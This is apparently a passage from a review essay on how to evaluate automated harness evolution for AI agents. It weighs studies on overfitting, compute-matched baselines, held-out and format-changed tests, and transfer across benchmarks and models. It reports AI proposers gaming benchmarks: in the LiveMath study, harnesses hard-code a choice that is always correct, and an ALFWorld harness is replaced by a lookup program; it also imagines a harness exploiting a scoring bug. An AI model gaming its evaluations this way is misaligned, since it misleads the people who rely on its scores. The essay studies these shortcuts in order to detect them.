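Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. They compared four methods, each with five attempts per task. The first made independent attempts with the initial harness. The second kept that harness but had the model revise its previous attempt. The third used a search method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) to evolve one harness for all tasks over five rounds. The fourth revised a separate harness for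 each task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. In the middle column, the agent received no test results and had to settle on one answer. In the last column, it learned whether each attempt had passed, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | No test results | Test results, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
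| Revised attempts | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One evolved harness | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness per task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the initial harness solved about 68% of tasks, with or without test results. Without test results, the evolved harness did slightly worse. With them, it beat the initial harness by only 2.1 points when each made a single attempt. The best method in both settings used the initial harness unchanged.

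The comparison is a useful check on claims that a search has found a better design, but it is not quite fair to harness search. In the last column, the successful attempt is chosen using the official tests, which a user with a new task usually doesn't have. Repeated attempts also use five times as much compute on every future task, whereas reusing a better harness takes no extra compute unless each run needs more. Measuring this advantage requires trying the evolved harness on new tasks.

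Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. They evolved a harness on the training tasks, chose a version by its validation score and ran that version on the test tasks. The test score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved.

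They conclude that the method overfits severely, but the data don't support so strong a claim. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success raises a model's score by 1.5 points. If repeated attempts at the same task have a variance of about 0.1, the average change has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real gain of 5 points could have gone undetected. Ten validation tasks are also far too few to pick the best of several similar harnesses. The search may have failed to find or recognize an improvement.

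### The same method with more updates

AHE did better in *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents that update themselves. The agent learned from 80 tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from the mathematics and physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It went through the tasks five times and updated its harness after every 20, for a total of 20 updates. A separate set of 35 validation tasks determined which version to report.

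That version solved 27 of 55 new tasks from the same sources, compared with 22 for the initial harness. On 80 questions from other subjects (computer science and engineering), it solved 23, compared with 18. Both gains are uncertain because each is five tasks in a single search. Another method, TF-GRPO, which learns by comparing groups of rollouts, matched AHE's validation gain of 17.1 points but gained only 3.6 points on new tasks from the same sources and lost 2.5 points on the other subjects.

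Zheng and colleagues also varied how many tasks AHE read before each update.

| Tasks per update | Completed updates | Change in validation score | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 of 40 | −14.3 | −14.5 |
| 20 | 20 of 20 | +17.1 | +9.1 |
| 40 | 10 of 10 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| 80 | 5 of 5 | −17.1 | −16.4 |

Each row comes from one search, so the table is weak evidence that 20 is the right number. It does show that a search can complete nearly all its updates and still make the agent much worse. Overfitting to the validation tasks can't explain the two large losses, because the validation scores fell just as far as the test scores.

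Software faults explain much of the damage. In the main search, the harness solved 34 of the 80 training tasks at the start but only 6 after the fourth pass, because an update had broken the code that builds messages to the model. The last pass repaired that code, and the final version solved 43. A search that trained only on Humanity's Last Exam never recovered, and its last version scored zero on every test set. Its third-pass version had gained 7.3 points on new tasks from the same source and 3.8 on the other subjects. Failures like these are easy to catch before the final test. Picking the version with the highest validation score, and including the baseline among the candidates, would have rejected all the broken versions.

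### Learning from one game to play another

Because selection can hide how well individual revisions work, Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version of each harness, whatever its development score. In their ARC-AGI-3 study, each of the 27 runs, or lineages, produced an initial harness and two revisions. The model read the records of five development games before each revision, and every version also played 20 held-out games. An agent scores higher, up to 100, for completing levels in few actions compared with people.

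They define the harness adaptation gap as the improvement on development games minus the improvement on held-out games. For revision t,

G_t = [ D(H_t) − D(H_0) ] − [ T(H_t) − T(H_0) ]

where D is the average development score, T is the average held-out score and H_0 is the initial harness. After two revisions, the development score had risen by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80, so the gap was 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The interval for the held-out gain ran from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped at all on average.

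Every lineage was judged on its second revision, regardless of how well it scored, so the gap can't come from selecting revisions that scored well by luck. The initial harnesses also scored about the same on both sets, 26.1 and 24.5. The models probably fitted their revisions to the games they had read about. But there were only five development games, and they may have been easier to improve on. When Lehmann and Vahdati left out one of the five at a time, the gap ranged from 3.0 to 7.8 points.

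The average combines large gains and large losses. Nine lineages gained more than five held-out points, three lost more than five and the other 15 changed by less. Some of this is noise, since ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. But when the researchers repeated the comparison for three lineages, they confirmed one large gain (30.8 points) and one large loss (16.6 points). The study could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more, so a modest average benefit remains quite possible.

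An after-the-fact rule of taking the version with the highest development score raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Choosing each lineage's best version by its held-out score would have given 6.13 points, so the rule achieved most of the possible gain.

Besides overfitting, cost cutting may explain some of the losses. The models were instructed to aim mainly for a high score but also to save money, and the average cost per held-out game fell from $10.30 to $7.57. Nine lineages became cheaper to run but scored lower. In one of them, the model replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a short memory, which cut the cost per game from $31 to $7 and the score from 44 to 22.

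Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on the same benchmark when the agent revised its harness while playing a game and was scored on that same game. The score was the best the agent reached within 2,000 actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average over 25 games was 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when the agent could revise it. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five longer strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, with 12 hours per game, revising the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

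These results measure adaptation to one game, because each harness was tested only on a game it had been revised on. For someone who wants to solve a particular game, the best score is the right measure, as in the discovery problems described at the start. The improvement isn't just from extra attempts, since both methods had the same budget. It doesn't conflict with Lehmann and Vahdati's small average gain, because they tested whether lessons from five games help in twenty others.

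### Restricting what the search may change and keep

The clearest evidence of transfer to different benchmarks comes from Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*. Their search can edit any part of the harness, but it limits the size of each step and the reasons for keeping it:

1. A candidate may combine only a few separate edits, three or four at the start of the search and one at the end.
2. Before a candidate runs, a language model reads the changed code and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the development tasks.
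3. A candidate can't replace the current harness if its score is further below the best so far than the noise band. The researchers set this band by running the unchanged baseline repeatedly.
4. Extra computation needs a matching gain. In the coding search, a candidate that passes seven more task attempts may use up to 185% more tokens. If its gain is within the noise band, it generally has to save tokens or introduce a new kind of component.
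5. The proposer receives a list of components that have brought no recent gain, with an instruction to remove them.

In the main comparison, all methods started from the same harness and used the same number of candidates in their search on 120 legal tasks. The results were then tested on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Harness | Development tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks |
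|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved on the held-out legal tasks, by 1.6 to 2.3 points, so they would have looked nearly equal in a test on that benchmark alone. On the other benchmarks, only RRSI gained more than a point. It also had the smallest development gain, 1.1 points, which gives it an adaptation gap of −1.2 on the legal tasks, compared with +1.3 for Meta-Harness.

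Tests with some of the restrictions removed support the explanation that the restrictions caused the gains to transfer to other benchmarks. Removing only the limits on proposals lowered the average on those benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.9, and removing only the acceptance rules lowered it to 41.0, although both changes raised the development score.

The table gives one score per method and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated searches. RRSI's harness also used 2.42 million tokens per task, 55% more than the baseline, and the comparison didn't include repeated attempts with the baseline, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. But computation alone can't account for the result, because the unrestricted version used 3.80 million tokens and transferred less.

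Xia and colleagues also found that gains transferred in two other fields. A harness evolved on engineering design problems gained 4.3 points on a different engineering benchmark, where simulators rather than an AI judge grade the designs. A coding harness evolved on Terminal-Bench raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 82.0% to 83.8%. This 1.8-point gain is less than the smallest difference Bjarnason and colleagues saw between the best and worst of ten runs of an unchanged agent, so on its own it is weak evidence.

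### Why some searches gained and others did not

The strength of the baseline is the best-supported explanation, because HarnessOpt-Bench varied it while keeping the proposers, tasks and budgets the same. It also fits DemoEvolve's large gain in Liar's Dice, where the baseline won well under half of the available reward. A weak harness often has faults that hurt performance on every task, so fixing them helps on new tasks too. After that, the remaining failures may be specific to a few tasks or beyond the model's ability. But a strong baseline doesn't rule out progress, since RRSI's gain on the three other benchmarks came from a harness that already scored 89.4% on its development tasks.

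Gains also seem to hold up better when each decision rests on more rollouts. Hong and colleagues used about 500 per candidate and Xia and colleagues used 240 in the legal search, while Wang and colleagues chose a version on ten tasks and Lehmann and Vahdati's models learned from five games. In the robot-agent study described earlier, only the search with 100 rollouts per evaluation clearly improved on held-out tasks. These studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the number of rollouts. Five seeds can also be enough when the improvement is very large, as in Liar's Dice.

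The evidence on feedback is less consistent. Access to full records helped Meta-Harness a lot in the text-classification experiment, but proposers in HarnessOpt-Bench requested them in only 7 of the 180 searches. Proposers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to gain less, though this doesn't show that reading is harmful, since a proposer may read more when it is stuck. Reliable scores seem to matter more. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the evolved harness beat the initial one only when the search had access to test results.

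The type of split affects how successful a search appears. All five methods in Xia and colleagues' comparison passed a test on new tasks from the same benchmark, but four gained less than a point on other benchmarks. Changing the model has a similar effect. The best combination on OfficeQA in HarnessOpt-Bench gained 0.67 with the model used during the search, but the same harnesses gained 0.46 and 0.17 with two other models.

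## What can a gain on held-out seeds still hide?

Held-out seeds change the dice or the order of the cards. The simulator, rules, scoring and opponents stay the same, so a trick that relies only on them will work on every seed. Suppose the dice game has a bug that lets a player bank the same total twice. A harness that uses the bug will beat the baseline on both the development seeds and the held-out seeds, and adding more held-out seeds will only narrow the interval around the inflated gain. A Liar's Dice harness could also make a real gain by exploiting one opponent's habit of challenging too late, but that gain may vanish against another opponent.

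In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such a trick a benchmark-wide shortcut, because it relies on a regularity that all the tasks in a benchmark share. It therefore still works on held-out tasks, unlike a task-specific shortcut such as recognizing one question and opening a known document.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a search's gain comes from shortcuts and how much from extra computation. They started with a baseline and an evolved harness that scored significantly higher on the search tasks, then built two more versions.

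A gain on held-out seeds can still come from extra computation or from shortcuts that exploit the benchmark. To check for the first, the evolved harness is compared with a baseline that uses equal computation. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls per task, the baseline runs ten times on each task, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the answers. To check for the second, the evolved harness is also tested without its shortcuts. An AI agent searches the code, prompts and records for mechanisms that rely on quirks of the benchmark, such as constant answers or lookup tables, and disables each one with the smallest change that works. A person reviews both the shortcuts it finds and the changes it makes.

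With S for the average score, the parts of the gain are

T = S(baseline with equal computation) − S(baseline)

O = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)

G = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(baseline with equal computation)

The total gain is T + O + G, where T is the gain from extra computation, O is the gain from overfitting, and G is the rest.

A harness evolved for a small Qwen model solved 13 more of 48 coding tasks than the baseline. It solved three fewer tasks when a warning about large patches was disabled. It also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the baseline, and the baseline solved three more tasks when it had three attempts at each instead of two. The remaining seven tasks of the gain may reflect a better design.

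Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, 21 of which had a significant gain. In those 21 settings, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%. Together they explained more than half the gain in 14 settings. The published shares, averaged by benchmark, vary widely.

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
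|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Nearly all the detected overfitting comes from two benchmarks, so the 54% figure depends as much on the choice of benchmarks as on harness search. A study with mostly coding tasks would have found a much smaller share.

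The remainder (G) is an upper limit on real improvement. In two of the SWE-bench settings, the audit found no shortcut and no extra computation, so the whole gain counted as remainder, yet both harnesses scored below the baseline on held-out tasks. When there is nothing to disable, G includes any luck in the winner's score and any fitting the audit missed.

A gain on held-out seeds can also come from extra computation, which usually helps on new tasks too. On CREATE, which rewards a large pool of good and varied answers, one evolved harness made 20 model calls per item. The baseline with the same number of calls recovered 49% of the gain, so a user could have had that part without any search. Similarly, in an equal-budget comparison by Wang and colleagues, repeated attempts with the initial harness did best.

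### Two shortcuts that passed the held-out test

In ALFWorld, an agent does chores in a text simulation, such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer and a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, as the agent's model. The baseline solved none of the 50 search games, and the evolved harness solved all of them. The evolved harness had grown from 66 to 503 lines of code, and it never called the model. It used fixed text patterns to identify the task, a table of likely locations for 47 objects, and recipes for the steps, such as using the fridge to cool something.

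This program also solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games. The split was stricter than a change of seeds, since 75 of those games belonged to three types of chore that the search games did not include. The program failed only eight games, so it solved at least 67 of the 75. It is a cheap and excellent solution for someone who only wants to finish ALFWorld games, but its score does not measure how well a language model acts in a household.

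The LiveMath shortcut is simpler. In many questions, one answer option is that another choice is right but mathematicians can prove something stronger. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it was correct every time.

All three search methods in the study found the shortcut. Meta-Harness wrote code that returns the option before calling the model. SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions, made it the default answer. Agentic Harness Engineering added a prompt telling the model to select it. With the Meta-Harness version, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions containing the option but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), for an overall test accuracy of 60%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question exposes the shortcut, but a researcher must already suspect that option to split the questions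 this way.

### Selecting on validation scores

A validation set can't expose the LiveMath shortcut either, because the same option appears there. It might still catch other kinds of overfitting, so Ding and colleagues tested it in 16 Meta-Harness settings. The proposer saw only the average validation score. After each search, they used the held-out tasks to test both the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score.

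Choosing by validation score raised the held-out score in 10 settings and lowered it in 6. If the two ways of choosing were equally good, validation would still do better in at least 10 of 16 settings about 23% of the time. The average effects look more favorable, with gains of 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 0.8 on LiveMath and 8.5 on SWE-bench, and a small loss on CREATE. Three of the four validation sets had only 18 to 36 items, so chance probably explains some of the six losses.

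In 14 of the 16 settings, the agent chosen by validation score still gained less on held-out seeds than the agent chosen by search score had gained during search. This would often happen even without shortcuts, because the winning search score is biased upward.

### When is a rule overfitted?

The 54% depends on someone deciding which mechanisms exploit the benchmark and which help with the task. The LiveMath option is easy to classify, but the warning about large patches is harder. It appeared when a patch added at least 12 lines, deleted at least 8, or repeated a line three times, and its message was that successful fixes are almost always a few lines long. Programmers commonly advise keeping bug fixes small, but these thresholds came from the search tasks and could discourage a correct larger patch. The audit counted the whole warning as overfitting.

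ALFWorld raises the same difficulty. Knowing that a fridge cools food is useful in any kitchen, unlike a text pattern that matches only the simulator's wording. In a program that never calls the model, disabling both leaves almost nothing that works, so the audit counts the entire gain as overfitting. Ding and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because the audit may miss shortcuts, but this is right only if the mechanisms they disabled would not have helped on other tasks.

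Zhu and colleagues distinguish legitimate adaptation from shortcuts by asking what solving the task requires. Writing "Answer: X" so that the scoring software can read the reply is adaptation, but preferring option C because it is often correct is a shortcut. For a coding agent, learning how a repository runs its tests is adaptation, while finding the future fix in the version history is a shortcut. The distinction also depends on how people will use the agent. A harness may rely on the name of an output field if the tool's provider guarantees it, but relying on the order of the fields is risky if that order just happens to be the same throughout the benchmark.

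### Changing the format but not the tasks

To find benchmark-wide shortcuts without a list of suspects, Zhu and colleagues let a second AI agent look for them. In their method, CHASE, each round has four steps:

1. The proposer edits the harness to raise its score.
2. The second agent, the Challenger, looks for a change to the benchmark's protocol that reduces the harness's gain. The protocol includes file names, folder layout, the order of search results and the format of tool output.
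3. Software checks that the questions, answers, documents, tools, limits and scoring have stayed the same.
4. If separate tasks confirm the loss, later versions of the harness must keep their gain under the changed protocol too.

The loss of gain is

[ R(H) − R(H₀) ] − [ R′(H) − R′(H₀) ]

where R is the score under the original protocol, R′ is the score under the changed one, H is the evolved harness and H₀ is the initial one. If the change simply makes the tasks harder for both, the two drops cancel.

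On OfficeQA, a small change in format turned a gain into a loss. The first evolved harness scored 8.2 points higher than the initial one on 49 questions. The Challenger then moved the text of each search result into a field labelled as table context, keeping the words in the same order, and the evolved harness scored 5.1 points lower than the initial one. In a confirmation test on 24 other questions, the change reduced the gain by 14 points. The new packaging of the results is a more likely cause than the position of the units, because this harness's score did not change any further when Zhu and colleagues also moved the units and notes. They had suspected that the harness relied on units being in their usual place, since 95% of the unit statements in the Treasury documents come directly before a table.

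For the final test, each method's harness ran on sealed tasks under both protocols. The table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, which screens edits for leaked task details and selects on held-out validation tasks. Gains are in percentage points over the initial harness.

| Benchmark | Sealed tasks | HarnessEvolve, original | HarnessEvolve, changed | CHASE, original | CHASE, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
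| Syn-Ledger | 208 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| OfficeQA | 76 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| FinanceBench | 45 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 21 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 |

The clearest result comes from Syn-Ledger, an artificial set of accounting questions with shortcuts built in. Each question comes with twelve documents, and the two that hold the evidence tend to have short names, sit in shallow folders and appear early in search results. On a changed version without these clues, HarnessEvolve lost 8.7 points of its gain, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 14.9. However, the initial harness, which no search had modified, also fell from 81.9% to 15.2%. This left far more room for improvement, which may explain part of CHASE's large gain on the changed version.

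The evidence from the real benchmarks is weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.8 points amounts to five of 105 attempts, and the intervals for the difference between the two methods include zero. On OfficeQA and FinanceBench, neither method lost any gain. The comparison on all three of these benchmarks also favors CHASE, because its search had to withstand the same changes used in the test. When table columns were reversed, a change not used in its search, CHASE's OfficeQA gain fell from 0.9 points to zero, although both figures are within the noise.

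In a card game, the equivalent test would be to rename the cards or reorder the list of legal moves, then run both harnesses again on the held-out seeds. For 30 Balatro seeds, the 60 extra games would cost about $128.

### What the proposer already knows

The ALFWorld proposer's program included a procedure for cooling chores, although the records the proposer read contained no such chores. Common sense may explain this procedure, but Ding and colleagues think the proposer also drew on prior knowledge of the benchmark, which is public and well known. If so, the search transferred a strong model's knowledge to a weak agent in the form of code.

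Dividing the seeds or tasks differently cannot remove this knowledge, because the proposer had it before the split. The proposer may also have known about Balatro beforehand, since players discuss its cards and strategies widely online. Such knowledge can legitimately help an agent that will play the real game, but it undermines a claim that the search learned to play from 60 development games. A researcher could check by asking the proposer for a harness before showing it any records. If that harness is already as good as the final one, the records contributed nothing.

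Newer tasks help if they appeared after the proposer's training. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for Python issues from 2025 and early 2026, then tested them on 108 Python issues from March 2026 and 107 issues from July, the latter mostly in other programming languages. Their best harness solved 42.3% of the March issues and 37.7% of the July ones, compared with 39.2% and 29.3% for the strongest competing method. The March test alone would have made the two methods look much closer. A proposer may still know the repositories that new issues come from.

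### Tests beyond new seeds

Each further test holds something different constant, so each catches a different problem.

| Test | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New task family or benchmark | Rules fitted to one benchmark | Prior knowledge that covers both |
| Altered rules or format | Memorized facts and fixed answers | Shortcuts that the change leaves intact |
| Another model in the same harness | Fixes for one model's habits | A harness that ignores the model |
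| Equal computation for the baseline | Gains from extra attempts | Any kind of overfitting |

Moving to a new benchmark can turn a gain into a loss. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, evolved harnesses on 100 coding tasks and tested them on 113 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. The initial harness solved 73.2%. Meta-Harness improved on the source tasks but scored 4.1 points below the initial harness on DeepSWE, while three other methods gained between 0.3 and 3.2 points. If the initial harness solves a share p of the tasks, and the new one repairs a share r of the failures but breaks a share q of the successes, the score changes by

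(1 − p)·r − p·q

The Meta-Harness version repaired 47% of the failures but broke 23% of the successes. With p at 0.732, breaking more than 17% of the successes was enough to lower the overall pass rate. A careless edit can do more damage to a better agent, which has more successes to break. Both percentages include some noise, since even an unchanged agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

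*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports similar losses for Meta-Harness between two secure-coding benchmarks, from 42.9% to 39.3% in one direction and from 46.7% to 36.7% in the other. Its own method gained 14.2 and 23.3 points. That method keeps general components separate from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), two methods that had learned from command-line tasks scored below the starting harness on software issues and used 11% to 29% more tokens. Their stored lessons stayed in the prompt at every call, whether or not they were relevant.

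Changing the rules of a game tests whether a harness calculates its strategy from the rules or uses a stored answer. In the dice game, candidate B stops at 20 points because the average gain and average loss from another roll are then equal, at 20/6 points each. If twos also end the turn, the best stopping point is 9 points. A harness that calculates the odds from the stated rules will stop there and average about 41 points over ten turns. One with the number 20 written into it will average about 31, although the two would have played identically on every held-out seed of the original game.

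Changing the model is the weakest check against benchmark-wide shortcuts. The ALFWorld program that never calls a model would get the same score with any model. *HarnessNet* (2026) evolved ALFWorld harnesses with one model and then substituted two others. These solved 69% and 50% of the test games, though both failed most of them without the harness. That is good evidence that the harness did not depend on the original model's habits, but any knowledge of ALFWorld built into the harness would transfer just as well. *HarnessCompass* (2026) found that a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on several code repositories, and raised its success rate on one of them from 45.5% to 63.6%.

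Testing whether a harness works with another model requires keeping the harness frozen while swapping the model. Huang and colleagues instead repeated the whole search with each of three models, and the overall score rose every time, for example from 13.9 to 29.2 with a small Qwen model. This is evidence that the search works with different models, but not that a harness found with one of them works with another. Results are also harder to interpret when several things change at once. Zhu and colleagues moved their frozen OfficeQA harnesses to FinanceBench and switched models at the same time, and CHASE's harness scored 73.2%, the same as the initial harness. The small OfficeQA gain had disappeared, if it was ever real, and the test could not separate the effect of the new documents from that of the new model.
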